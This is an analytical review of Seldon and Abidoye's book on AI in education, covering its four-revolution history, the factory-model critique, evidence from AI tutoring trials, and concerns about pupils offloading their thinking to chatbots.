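# The Fourth Education Revolution by Anthony Seldon and Oladimeji Abidoye: its argument about AI in education and its reception

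## The book, its authors and the four education revolutions

*The Fourth Education Revolution* is a book by Anthony Seldon and Oladimeji Abidoye about the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on schools and universities. The University of Buckingham Press published it on 30 April 2018 with the subtitle "Will Artificial Intelligence Liberate or Infantilise Humanity?" Seldon and Abidoye hold that AI is "the biggest change to education since the printing press", a line used in the University of Buckingham's launch notice, *Fourth Education Revolution sounds the death knell for exams and lecture halls* (2018). They also think that politicians and educators have failed to notice it coming, and that the outcome could be very good or very bad.

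Seldon ran two English independent schools, Brighton College and then Wellington College, before he became vice-chancellor (the executive head) of the University of Buckingham in 2015. At Wellington he put happiness and mindfulness on the timetable. He is also a historian who has written biographies of many British prime ministers. Swift (2018), in *Rise of the machines*, an interview for the *Spectator*, describes Abidoye as a research student at Buckingham. Seldon and Abidoye spoke to many specialists for the book. Alex Beard, in *The fourth education revolution*, a review for the newspaper *Schools Week*, singles out one of them, Demis Hassabis, a founder of the London AI company DeepMind.

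Few readers in 2018 would have pictured AI in a classroom as a chatbot, since ChatGPT was more than four years away. The public image was a humanoid robot. The University of Buckingham announced the book, under a working title, in *Robots will replace teachers in the next ten years, Vice-Chancellor reveals* (2017), and Seldon talked of Californian programs that would learn to read pupils' brains and expressions. The House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) lists a humanoid robot called Pepper among the witnesses for 16 October. The products that schools could buy were plainer. Priya Lakhani, founder of the British company CENTURY Tech, told the committee in January 2019 that her software tracked what each pupil knew, how fast they worked and where they lost focus, and used that record to fill the gaps. Seldon and Abidoye projected that adaptive software of this kind would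 develop into a virtual teacher who would accompany one student for years.

### Four revolutions

Seldon and Abidoye use "education revolution" to mean a change in how people learn so deep that it alters who learns, where, and from whom. They count three in the past and say a fourth has begun. *The Fourth Education Revolution Reconsidered* (Seldon, 2020), the revised edition, sets out this sequence in its first chapter, and it matches the one Beard found in the 2018 text.

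The first revolution was learning from other people, in families, groups and tribes. It had no single place or date. The chapter's earliest evidence is stone tools from Ethiopia, about 2.5 million years old, which suggest that parents showed children how to cut flesh and grind bone. Knowledge of hunting, fire, camps and migration passed down the same way, and daily life changed very little for a very long time. The dating is loose, since the chapter opens with a span of "three to five million years", while Seldon's 2023 article for the private school group Nord Anglia, *The Fourth Education Revolution*, gives five million, which is earlier than any stone tool yet found.

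Writing caused the second revolution. After the last Ice Age, people settled, farmed and built cities, in Mesopotamia by 3500 BC, in Egypt by 3200 BC, and later in India and China. People in cities needed to record taxes, wages, contracts and sacred texts. Writing is hard, and children don't pick it up by watching their parents work, so someone had to teach it systematically, which led to schools. The first schools for writing, called "tablet houses", appeared in Mesopotamia by about 2500 BC. One tablet from around 2000 BC describes a boy who brings his lunch, eats it under supervision and learns by repetition and copying from a master called the "school father". This is the best-argued step in the sequence because it explains how a new technology changed education, by creating a skill that the old way of learning could not pass on.

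The third revolution brought education to the masses. Seldon and Abidoye attribute it to the printing press and industrialisation. Seldon dates it to roughly 500 years ago and adds the worldwide growth of universities. But Gutenberg was printing in the 1450s, and England did not legislate for elementary schools in every district until 1870. For most of the four centuries between, the majority of English children had little or no schooling. Printing made mass education possible, but it is much less clear that printing caused it.

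The fourth revolution rests on AI's collection and analysis of very large data sets, together with virtual reality, which surrounds the user with a simulated scene, and augmented reality, which lays digital images over the real one. The revised edition places us in its "early morning", with misty patches. Unlike the other three revolutions, it has not happened yet. Numbering it fourth makes a forecast look like the next step in a series, and writers count the steps differently. In *Historical perspective on educational technology*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes, an early builder of computer-based teaching, counted the great ancient libraries as a separate revolution and noted that Korea and China had printed from blocks three or four hundred years before Gutenberg. The Carnegie Commission on Higher Education's *The fourth revolution* (1972) had already given that title to the instructional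 technology of its day.

### Five failures of the factory model

Seldon and Abidoye call the schooling of the third revolution the factory model, in which a class of pupils of the same age follows one teacher at one pace towards the same exams. In their view, it has five failings: it has not overcome entrenched social immobility, it holds every pupil to a single rate of progress, it overloads teachers with administration, it does not fit learning to the individual, and it develops a narrow range of knowledge and skills.

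Seldon expanded on the list in *Why education needs artificial intelligence*, in the local magazine Henley Life. He said that social mobility in Britain was falling, and that children in deprived areas got worse teaching and seldom went on to study physics, maths or languages. He also said that age was a poor guide to understanding. In a later article, The National's *AI's transformation of global education is only just getting started*, he imagined a 13-year-old who works at the level of a 10-year-old in languages and an 18-year-old in mathematics, and whom a single class would fail in both subjects. On workload, he told Henley Life that half of London's teachers were leaving within five years, worn out by paperwork. On individuality, he talked mostly about unhappiness, saying that one in three young people report anxiety, distress or depression by 18.

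These problems are real, but not all of them come from the factory model. Those of pace and personalisation do, though they are nearly the same complaint. The link to workload is more doubtful. In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) for its "Fourth Industrial Revolution" inquiry, Seldon told MPs that December that officials were fixated on A-level results and on reports from Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate. Much of a teacher's paperwork serves those demands, and a minister could reduce it without any new technology. The link to social immobility is the weakest. The independent schools that Seldon led also put pupils of one age in a room with a teacher and enter them for the same exams, and their pupils do very well. Money, smaller classes and the families they draw on set those schools apart. When Seldon promised "an Eton or Wellington-style education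 for all" in 2017, he was proposing to spread the advantages of two schools that use the model he condemns.

The charge of narrowness depends on a view of intelligence that Seldon takes from Howard Gardner, the Harvard psychologist who proposed in the 1980s that people have several distinct intelligences instead of one general ability. Gardner's question, as Seldon put it to the MPs, is "How is this student intelligent?", whereas an exam measures only how intelligent the student is. At his own schools Seldon used a version with eight intelligences, which he arranges in *Anthony Seldon on the Future of Education* as an octagon of four pairs: personal and social, creative and physical, moral and spiritual, logical and linguistic. He thinks schools teach the last pair and neglect the rest. He likes to derive "educate" from a Latin word for leading out, so that a teacher's job is to draw out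 talents the child already has. Beard found the 2018 book "urgent and powerful" in its case for independent thinking, emotional intelligence, creativity, citizenship and eventually wisdom.

Seldon's octagon differs somewhat from Gardner's theory, which includes musical and spatial intelligence but no moral or spiritual kind. Psychologists who measure ability have criticised Gardner's theory because people who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on the others, which is hard to reconcile with separate intelligences. How far this criticism weakens the book's argument depends on how Seldon and Abidoye use the word "intelligence". The Chartered College of Teaching's *What should we be teaching in the age of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a passage of the 2018 book that describes intelligences as abilities "deemed to be valuable to the individual or society, or both", which is a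 judgement about worth. One can accept that schools should cultivate kindness and craft as well as algebra without believing that each depends on a separate mental faculty. The criticism matters only if a school expects software to diagnose and train eight such faculties, which have not been shown to exist.

### Was there ever a factory?

The title invites comparison with the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a phrase the World Economic Forum made popular in January 2016. The revised edition makes the link explicit, saying that we have heard much about the fourth industrial revolution and must now wake up to its educational counterpart. But the two sequences share little beyond the number four, and nothing in the industrial one supports the educational one. The industrial sequence usually starts with steam in the eighteenth century, followed by electricity, computing, and then AI and connected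 machines. Its first three revolutions therefore all fall within the book's third education revolution.

A more serious problem is that Seldon and Abidoye's history of the classroom contradicts itself. The revised edition opens by stating that our forebears in 1600 would recognise today's schools and universities, because they have a teacher with authority at the front, pupils grouped by age in classes of 20 to 50, a day divided into subjects, libraries, regular tests and graded exams. Yet Seldon and Abidoye also call this arrangement a factory model, and factories in the modern sense did not exist in 1600, so they could not have shaped a classroom that old. Seldon told Swift that the model arose "some 500 years ago" from industrialisation and printing together, which puts industrialisation about 250 years too early.

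Historians of education doubt both halves of this claim. In an interview that Ravitch (2019) reproduces in *Valerie Strauss Interviews Historian Jack Schneider*, Schneider thinks that even a visitor from the early twentieth century would recognise little more than the desks, the chalkboards, the textbooks and some of the power that adults hold over children. The subjects, the organisation of the day, class sizes and the support for pupils have all changed since then, he says, and most teachers then had little training. In Holy Cross Magazine's *American schools are modeled after factories and treat students like widgets*, he calls the factory story "an invented history full of errors and omissions", told by people who know little about how factories worked. Schneider is discussing American schools, but nothing suggests that English schools stayed the same over that century.

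Audrey Watters (2015), a writer on the history of educational technology, argues in *The Invented History of 'The Factory Model of Education'* that reformers made up a factory past to justify an "upgrade" to software. In her view, the software would do much the same job, but control would pass from teachers to engineers and from government to the market. In *Notes on the Invented History*, Watters (2015) reports that she searched Google's scanned books and found no mention of a "factory model of education" in the 1840s, when the online teacher Salman Khan says the model reached America. Use of the phrase grew rapidly only after 1970, the year the futurologist Alvin Toffler described schools as relics of an industrial age in *Future Shock*.

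People did compare schools to factories during the industrial revolution, however, even if they did not use the phrase. Caulfield (2014), in *The Original Factory Education Was a Personalized Learning Experiment*, quotes a clergyman who in 1820 praised the Madras system by comparing a school to "the various machinery of a cloth manufactory". In that system, older pupils, called monitors, taught small groups of younger ones under a single master. Joseph Lancaster ran a similar system, which Stevenson (2015) treats as the first use of technology for mass education, with a reach that most later inventions never matched. These examples are awkward for Seldon and Abidoye's argument. Monitorial schools grouped children by attainment and moved them up as they mastered each step, which is closer to what Seldon and Abidoye want from AI than to what they want to abolish.

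Michael Horn, an American advocate of personalised learning, offers a better defence in Education Next's *The Quest for an “Automatic Teacher”*, a review of Watters's later book on teaching machines. He concedes that many of the features came to America from Prussia and had nothing to do with mills, but he keeps the label and cites the historians David Tyack and Larry Cuban to support it. The label can still describe a resemblance even if it doesn't explain where these features came from, and anyone who has sat through a lesson pitched at the middle of a class of thirty knows what Seldon means.

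Watters's suspicion about motives does not fit Seldon very well either. Years before he wrote about AI, he published a pamphlet called *An End to Factory Schools* (2009), and *Just another brick in the wall* (Seldon, 2011) called British schools "joyless production lines". He also warned the MPs that technology companies would make fortunes out of schools if nobody took charge.

The factory model describes schools fairly well but is poor history, which matters for the forecast. Seldon and Abidoye need the classroom to be both very old, to show that change is overdue, and about to vanish. Beard quotes the 2018 text as saying, "Barely a single facet of this education system will remain unchanged." But an arrangement that has lasted so long may have more than habit keeping it in place. In the early 1990s, Larry Cuban reviewed a decade of personal computers in American schools and recalled that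 film, radio and television had come with similar promises. He put his conclusion in the title, *Computers Meet Classroom: Classroom Wins*. AI may well be different in kind from a film projector, but the case for that has to rest on what AI can do, because the classroom's long history suggests, if anything, that it will last.

### The revised edition

Seldon published the new version, with Timothy Metcalf joining Abidoye as co-author, on 5 October 2020. The publisher had moved the date forward because of the pandemic. In the University of Buckingham's notice of publication, *Sir Anthony Seldon Reconsiders the Future of Education in Light of COVID-19* (2020), Seldon says that AI had seemed "a vague irrelevance" to education two years before and was now a necessity. This conflates AI with remote teaching. Most schools that closed in 2020 turned to video calls and online worksheets, which is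 a reason to take remote teaching seriously but little evidence that education needs AI.

The introduction is more cautious than the publicity. In *The Fourth Education Revolution Reconsidered*, Seldon, Metcalf and Abidoye (2020) concede that AI had not been the "game-changer" against Covid-19 that its advocates had suggested. They also cite the British exams fiasco of that summer, when an algorithm adjusted the grades of students who had sat no exams and ministers had to abandon the results. The algorithm was a statistical formula and involved no machine learning. They warn that better data and stronger computers also make it easier for authoritarian governments to abuse the technology and for companies to manipulate people, and they give this as the reason for the new subtitle, "Will Artificial Intelligence Enrich or Diminish Humanity?"

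The revised edition also changes the book's vocabulary. It uses "4.0" for AI and related technologies, and "Education 4.0" for the schooling they would make possible, and three of its ten chapters have the term in their titles. Others were already using the term on a different timescale. Gilly Salmon, in *May the Fourth Be with You*, counts Education 1.0 to 3.0 alongside the growth of the Web and the industrial revolutions of the past 250 years, so her whole sequence would fit inside Seldon and Abidoye's third revolution.

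## The hopeful case: AI tutors, freed teachers and the end of exams

The hopeful case in *The Fourth Education Revolution* starts by breaking education into tasks and asking which of them a machine could do. Seldon and Abidoye take this method from Richard and Daniel Susskind, who use it to study the future of the professions. Seldon and Abidoye's model of education has ten parts, which the blog Independent Head listed in a summary of the book in August 2018. Five belong to the student: memorising knowledge, applying it, turning it into understanding, assessing oneself and diagnosing one's own gaps, and reflecting to learn independently. The other five belong to the teacher, and Seldon and Abidoye expect AI to change every one of them.

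| The teacher's task | What the 2018 book expects |
|---|---|
| Preparing material | "Curation specialists" work with AI to write and choose material for each type of student |
| Organising the classroom | Pods and open spaces replace classrooms, and sensors track each student's physical and mental state |
| Keeping every student engaged | AI presents the material visually, which makes much of the teacher's explaining redundant |
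| Setting and marking assignments | AI assesses work in real time, so feedback comes while it is still useful |
| Preparing students for final exams and writing reports | Continuous reporting of data replaces both |

Under the scheme, machines would do much of the teacher's work, while students would still do the learning and take more responsibility for it "even from a young age". This division is sensible, because having a program mark essays saves teachers time, but students don't learn by having a program write essays for them. However, the book doesn't apply the division consistently. It makes students responsible for self-diagnosis, yet the virtual teacher would do much of that for them.

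Seldon and Abidoye think it neither possible nor desirable for AI to eliminate teachers. This is a softer position than Seldon's 2017 forecast, which the teachers' magazine Tes headlined *Machines will replace teachers within 10 years*. The ten years end in nine months, and no national school system is close to replacing its teachers with machines. A year after the forecast, Seldon assured Swift that machines would take over the "pointy end" of teaching without reducing the number of teachers.

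### A day in the predicted school

According to the University of Buckingham's summary of the book, each student in a "smart school" begins the day by talking to a teacher about what to do, then sets their own work and does it with a virtual teacher, which continually assesses their progress. Students move at their own pace, so a child of 11 could be studying maths at university level. The world's best teachers and subject specialists still give some lessons, in classes as small as ten, presumably from a distance, since Seldon and Abidoye expect that teachers will no longer need to be in the room. A student reading *Beowulf* could walk around the poem's setting in three dimensions and meet its characters.

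The human teacher becomes a personal tutor who helps with problems and looks after the student's welfare, character, and social, cultural and sporting life. The virtual teacher is also available in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays. It appears on a screen or as a hologram, and its face ages along with the student. Students who get bored with the face can have a new one. The school building has no classrooms, but it has gardens, locally generated power, and animals that the students help to look after.

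Individual attention matters more to this case than the gardens and holograms. Seldon gave MPs the example of a pupil in a class of thirty who has a question about translating a verb. The teacher doesn't notice, and the pupil misses the point. Families with money solve this by hiring a tutor, and it works. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the average benefit of tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3 standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the range past about one in eight of their peers. But intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student a year, and schools struggle to staff them. If software could supply even half of that benefit to every child for a few pounds, it would be among the most valuable things ever to happen to schools.

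The effect on teachers is less clear. Beard reports that Seldon and Abidoye hope freed time will make teaching the most prestigious profession of the future. But they also recognise that many teachers most enjoy helping students to learn a subject and develop as people, and they ask what remains if machines do both. Their answer is retraining and "a completely new mindset". That may suit someone who went into teaching to look after children, but it offers much less to someone who became a physics teacher because they love physics.

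### The end of exams and lecture halls

Seldon and Abidoye write that "the all-conquering cumulative exam is going to die" and that we should celebrate. If software tracks every day what a student does and doesn't understand, teachers learn little new from an exam in June, and they learn it too late to help. This is a convincing argument against using exams to diagnose gaps in learning.

But exams also let universities and employers compare applicants from different schools, and they show what a student can do alone, which matters more now that students have chatbots. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of trials, describes one at the Technical University of Munich in which 452 beginners in programming did a 90-minute exercise with an AI tutor built to guide them in steps, with unrestricted ChatGPT, or with neither. Both AI groups scored higher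 on the exercise, but a supervised test without help showed that they had learned no more than the others. Continuous assessment of the exercise would have credited them with progress they had not made.

Software could get round this by testing students without help at intervals, but if those tests are supervised they are still exams, only shorter and more frequent. Independent Head's otherwise enthusiastic review expressed disappointment that the book did not explain how anyone would dismantle GCSEs and A-levels, the English exams taken at 16 and 18, or how long that would take. By 2026 Seldon himself was proposing to keep some exams.

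The book predicts the end of university lecture halls as students watch lectures online. Oxford could become redundant as virtual teaching improves. There might be more local universities, while some institutions might charge fees of up to £40,000, over four times the £9,250 that English universities could charge home undergraduates in 2018. Employers may stop looking at grades because they will have much fuller information about each applicant. Universities could cease to exist unless they bring students together to share what they learn.

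These predictions are more consistent than they first appear. If good teaching becomes cheap and available anywhere, students can get it near home, and an expensive university has to sell something else, such as the company of other students. The threat to Oxford is more interesting than the threat to lectures, because Oxford specialises in tutorials, in which an academic teaches one, two or three students, and a virtual teacher would imitate exactly that. But Oxford also selects its students fiercely, and employers value that selection, which an AI tutor does not replace.

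In the best evidence from universities, lecturers have a larger role than the book gives them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on classes whose instructors designed the AI tools. After allowing for earlier results, students in these classes scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those in control classes, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers measured this mostly with supervised exams on paper, so the evidence for AI relies on a form of assessment whose end the book welcomes.

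### Three times the rate

Seldon told the House of Commons Education Committee on 11 December 2018 that lessons took up 85% of the day in a state school, and that with the new technology they would need only 25% or 30%. Pupils would learn the same amount or "often far more", because the software would go at each pupil's pace, monitor their eyes, mouths and voices, and draw them back when their attention slipped. They would do the academic curriculum at "three times the rate", he said. The other 70% of the day would go to singing, dancing, painting, sport, projects, starting businesses, and reading to elderly people or younger pupils.

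His evidence was thin. He pointed to schools in California "and elsewhere" that spent only 30% of their time on maths, languages, English and physics, but he did not name them, give their results or describe their intake. He also cited a 2015 report by the Harvard economist David Deming, which in his view shows that schools teach the skills that algorithms can copy. That is an argument about what to teach, not how fast pupils can learn it. The 85% figure is also loose, because English state schools already teach art, music and PE.

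John Baruch, who ran a centre for education and the fourth industrial revolution at Leeds Beckett University, shared much of Seldon's enthusiasm but warned the MPs about motivation. He said most children's motivation comes from a personal relationship with a teacher or parent, and technology has to support that relationship. Seldon did not reply directly, though his model keeps a human mentor for every student, which partly addresses this concern. But children often come to trust a teacher by being taught something difficult, and a mentor who never teaches the subject cannot build trust that way.

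Lucy Powell, a Labour MP on the committee, liked the vision but doubted that any government would allow it. In recent years, she said, "any space that is created just gets filled with more rote learning", such as more poems and formulae to memorise. Seldon first agreed with her about rote learning, saying that a pupil who knows the words of a poem but not its meaning might as well learn a telephone directory. Later he said that the traditional subjects would stay, in a shorter and more engaging form, and that the committee could push the Department for Education and the rest of Whitehall to act. Neither reply deals with her objection, because if pupils can cover the syllabus in a third of the time, a minister who wants better exam results can fill the time saved with more material.

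Duncan Baldwin of the Association of School and College Leaders, who spoke after Seldon, thought funding, accountability and workload would stall any attempt at change. Seldon's own evidence supports this. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, asked how he would answer traditionalists, and Seldon said that the best schools already combine strong exam results with creativity and character. Seven years earlier, he said, he had sent Downing Street a list of 50 state schools that did both, and "zilch happened." If 50 state schools had managed this by 2011 without AI, a lack of technology was not what held back the rest.

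### What trials of AI tutors have found

No trial has tested Seldon's central figure by cutting lessons to a third of the day and checking whether pupils still learn as much. But researchers have tested the underlying assumption that software can tutor well, by randomly assigning students to study with or without an AI tutor.

The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) report one of the most encouraging results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Their seven-week trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools that use Eedi's maths platform. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform gave them a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, an AI model trained for teaching. A human tutor read each of LearnLM's messages before it was sent and could rewrite it. On the second attempt, 65.4% of pupils got the question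 right after a hint, 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 93.0% after a chat with LearnLM.

Pupils faced a harder test in the first question on the next topic, which they answered without help. Those tutored by LearnLM got it right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor and 56.2% for those given hints. LearnLM's lead over human tutors could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. On this evidence, LearnLM was about as good as a human tutor. The human tutors approved 74.4% of its 3,617 draft messages without changes, and found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

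But LearnLM never worked alone, and the tutors' edits support Baruch's argument. The most common reason for editing a message, in 44.3% of cases, was to adjust the pace before the model's questions frustrated the pupil. Another fifth of the edits changed the tone. One tutor missed being able to greet a child she had helped before, because the model had no record of their earlier sessions. Google and Eedi were also testing their own product, over a few weeks, in a subject where answers are clearly right or wrong. Eedi's *Launched* announces a second trial with 1,525 pupils in ten British schools and a standardised test, but a human checks every message from the AI in that trial too.

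Medly, a tutoring platform for GCSE science, works without that supervision. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) assigned English pupils in Years 9 and 10, mostly aged 13 to 15, to either Medly or revision of their own choosing for half an hour a week over four weeks. The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test, compared with 11.39 for the others, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Seldon and Abidoye would be pleased that disadvantaged pupils seem to have benefited about as much as the rest, though there were too few of them to be sure.

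There are good reasons for caution. Of the 929 pupils who began, only 644 took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than out of the Medly group. AI marked the answers before teachers checked them, and Medly paid for the evaluation. Because the pupils were revising topics that a teacher had already taught them, the trial is evidence for Medly as a revision aid but does not show whether software could replace the lesson.

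The largest trial had the most sobering results. Over two school years, Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee where pupils who were behind in maths already had a daily catch-up session of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen year groups, these pupils used exercises from Khan Academy, a free online learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. The other year groups carried on with a mix of teaching, worksheets and ordinary software. The AI groups gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, or 0.14 for a pupil who took part throughout the second year. Khan Academy's exercises produce similar gains without AI.

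The pupils could reach the tutor with one click but mostly didn't use it. Although 96% tried it, the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) covers two trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Nearly half the children left to use the platform independently never did, even though they had time set aside for it. When adults sat with the children and encouraged them, use rose by a few minutes a week at most.

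In Eedi's trial, by contrast, the platform opened the chat as soon as a pupil made a mistake, and a human was at the other end. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice. That may help, and the AI tutors of 2026 are much better than those of 2024, but a pupil who doesn't want to think about fractions can ignore a better tutor just as easily. The book's ten-part model leaves memorising, applying and understanding to the student, and the plan stalled at those stages in Tennessee.

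Studies comparing AI and human tutors have reached different results. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American graduate school entrance test. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) covers a study in which one AI tool struggled to give students good feedback. Graduate school applicants have a motive to use whatever tutor they get, which a reluctant 13-year-old may lack.

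The evidence for "three times the rate" is even weaker. Oreopoulos and Low cite a two-lesson experiment at Harvard in which physics undergraduates learned roughly twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-designed class, on a test taken immediately afterwards. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review from November, counts 52 studies that can establish cause and effect, up from 20 in March. So far they suggest that a well-designed AI tutor can help willing students by a worthwhile amount, but by far less than would be needed to cut the timetable by two-thirds.

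### Teachers' hours and England's tutoring programme

The promise that AI would free teachers' time has held up better, on a small scale. Researchers tested Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from the publicly funded Oak National Academy, with 464 primary teachers in 108 English schools in autumn 2025. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that teachers with Aila spent two and a half hours a week on planning and resources, compared with three hours and 19 minutes for those without it. An earlier trial of ChatGPT found a somewhat larger saving of 31%. In both trials, teachers used the tool less as the weeks went by, and fewer than one in five of those with Aila felt it had meaningfully influenced their teaching.

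A saving of 49 minutes is welcome, especially to new teachers, who were among those most likely to benefit, but it is less than 2% of a full-time teacher's working week of around 50 hours. Preparation is only the first of the five teaching tasks in the book's model, and faster marking might save more time. Even so, Powell's warning applies to staff as well as pupils, because a head or a minister can fill the time that either group gains.

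The British government has adopted the book's hope for social mobility as policy. Kenney (2026) reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that the Department for Education will try out AI tutoring tools in England's schools to help children whose families cannot pay for a private tutor. The department thinks up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in Years 9 and 10 could benefit within two years. Tutors have asked ministers to consult them first because they fear the tools will lack human oversight and put children's safety at risk. By late June, the government had picked six British firms to help develop the tools (Computer Weekly, *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, 2026).

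The department is buying in a market where a pilot it backed found most firms' claims about their educational technology "impossible to substantiate", according to Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*. Better evidence is coming from trials that the Education Endowment Foundation invites secondary schools to join in spring and summer 2027, with particular attention to poorer pupils, in *EEF launches three landmark studies*. The trials will show whether AI helps pupils who study with it, but the programme also depends on pupils turning to the tutor when they are stuck, which those in Tennessee seldom did.

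## The dangers: infantilised children, lost agency and misuse of children's data

The pupils in Tennessee barely used their AI tutor. The subtitle of *The Fourth Education Revolution* raises the opposite danger, that people will let machines think and decide for them until they stop developing as capable adults. Seldon and Abidoye call this infantilisation. Seldon also fears for people's agency, their ability to form aims, judge and choose for themselves, and for the privacy of children whose AI tutors record them.

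### Infantilisation

The fear is that if a machine did some of children's thinking for them, they would make less effort. Abilities such as writing an argument or solving an equation grow through effort, so the children wouldn't develop them and would reach adulthood unable to manage without the machine.

Seldon has repeated the warning for eight years in much the same words. *Is teaching facing artificial intelligence Armageddon?*, Fitzgerald's Irish Examiner article about the 2018 book, quotes its warning that we may be "sleepwalking into the biggest potential disaster of modern times". In December 2018, Seldon told the House of Commons Education Committee that AI "will infantilise our children" if the country did not get on top of it. In a later, undated remark carried by the news digest EdCentral, he combined the two warnings, saying that Britain was "sleepwalking into disaster" as AI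 infantilised its children.

Seldon's fullest statement of this concern in his own words is *We are educating our children to be redundant in a digital world*, an undated article for the London newspaper City AM. He thinks AI could infantilise adults as well as children without their noticing. He asks readers how often they have used generative AI in the past 24 hours, how often they did two years ago, and whether their initiative is suffering. He also mentions studies in which medical specialists who relied on AI began to lose their abilities.

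He probably has in mind a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out suspicious growths. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. It also concerns adults who may have lost skills they already had. Seldon and Abidoye fear something worse, that children will never learn some skills and so will have none to recover.

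### What happens when pupils offload their thinking

Researchers call the first step cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. This is often harmless, and few people regret no longer working out square roots by hand. It becomes a problem when pupils use a tool to do the exercises that were supposed to teach them.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) reports the cleanest test, an experiment by Bastani and colleagues at a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they sat a test with no help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their notes and textbooks, with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a guarded version of the same model. Teachers had supplied the guarded version with solutions and common mistakes,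 and it gave hints instead of answers.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. On the test without help, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, while the guarded tutor group did about as well as the books-only group. Many students had simply asked the plain chatbot for the answer. They did not think they had learned less, which supports Seldon's point about not noticing.

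This is good evidence for the first three steps, though only from a few weeks in one school. The 2023 chatbot also got many of the problems wrong, so some students were copying its mistakes. A 2026 model would rarely make those mistakes, but students have even less reason to check the work of a chatbot that is always right.

*In an AI-dominated world, schools must focus on real intelligence* (Stout, 2026) describes a much larger study in China that points the same way. Researchers from Stockholm University and the University of Hong Kong followed about 27,000 students aged 12 to 18 for 30 months. After the students took up generative AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the average time they spent on an assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Their scores in monthly exams without AI fell by 20% within six months. Their results in high-stakes entrance exams also declined, but more slowly.

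Students in that study chose for themselves whether to use AI, and those already losing interest in school may have been the most eager to use it. Stout, who runs a school with a classical curriculum, also takes a side in this debate. But the results closely match those of the Turkish experiment. The students did better work while they had AI and worse work once it was gone, so a teacher who saw only their homework would have thought they were improving.

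Other evidence is weaker. *Pupils in England are losing their thinking skills because of AI* (Weale, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of secondary teachers said they had seen pupils' critical thinking decline. Teachers notice things that tests miss, but they can't easily separate the effects of AI from those of phones, the pandemic or an unusually difficult year group. In *How to teach kids in the age of AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026), the Los Angeles headteacher Conrad Hughes mentions that falling scores in PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, have been linked to chatbots. But scores had already dropped sharply in the 2022 round, which pupils sat before ChatGPT came out.

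There are also contrary findings. De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary students practised English with a chatbot while teachers guided them. The students scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than classmates outside the programme on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. Some of that gain must come from the extra lessons, since the comparison group had none, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots in general make children stupid. The British pupils on Eedi's platform also did at least as well on the next topic after chatting with an AI as after chatting with a human.

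Even Jared Cooney Horvath, a determined critic, accepts that adaptive tutors help in narrow subjects with clear answers, such as arithmetic and spelling, according to an account of his book *The Digital Delusion* in the Chinese newspaper 新京报 (*我们的孩子正在被“AI降维”吗？*, 2026). But he doubts that pupils can apply what they learn to work outside the program, or that software can distinguish a pupil who understands from one who guessed well.

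Whether AI helps or harms pupils depends mostly on whether they still do the thinking themselves. Pote (2026), in workshop slides for schools from Royal Holloway, University of London, distinguishes guided, reflective use from passive offloading, and adds that disadvantage and special needs also change the effect. Passive offloading is common and carries a real risk of infantilisation, but schools can do something about it. Whether it produces dependent adults is unknown, because no child has yet used these tools throughout their schooling. Seldon acknowledged part of this uncertainty in *Sarah Tucker interviews Sir Anthony Seldon on AI* (Tucker, 2026), where he said that there was no reliable data yet on how reliance on machines might harm young people's sense of identity, and that causes were very hard to establish.

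### The exam regulator's warning

Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator of Ofqual, which oversees exams in England, has come close to Seldon's position from a very different starting point. At the Confederation of School Trusts' annual conference in October 2026, he warned against "undiscriminating use of AI" and compared it with the harm done by giving young people unlimited smartphone access. Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026) reports that he called the outsourcing of students' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential.

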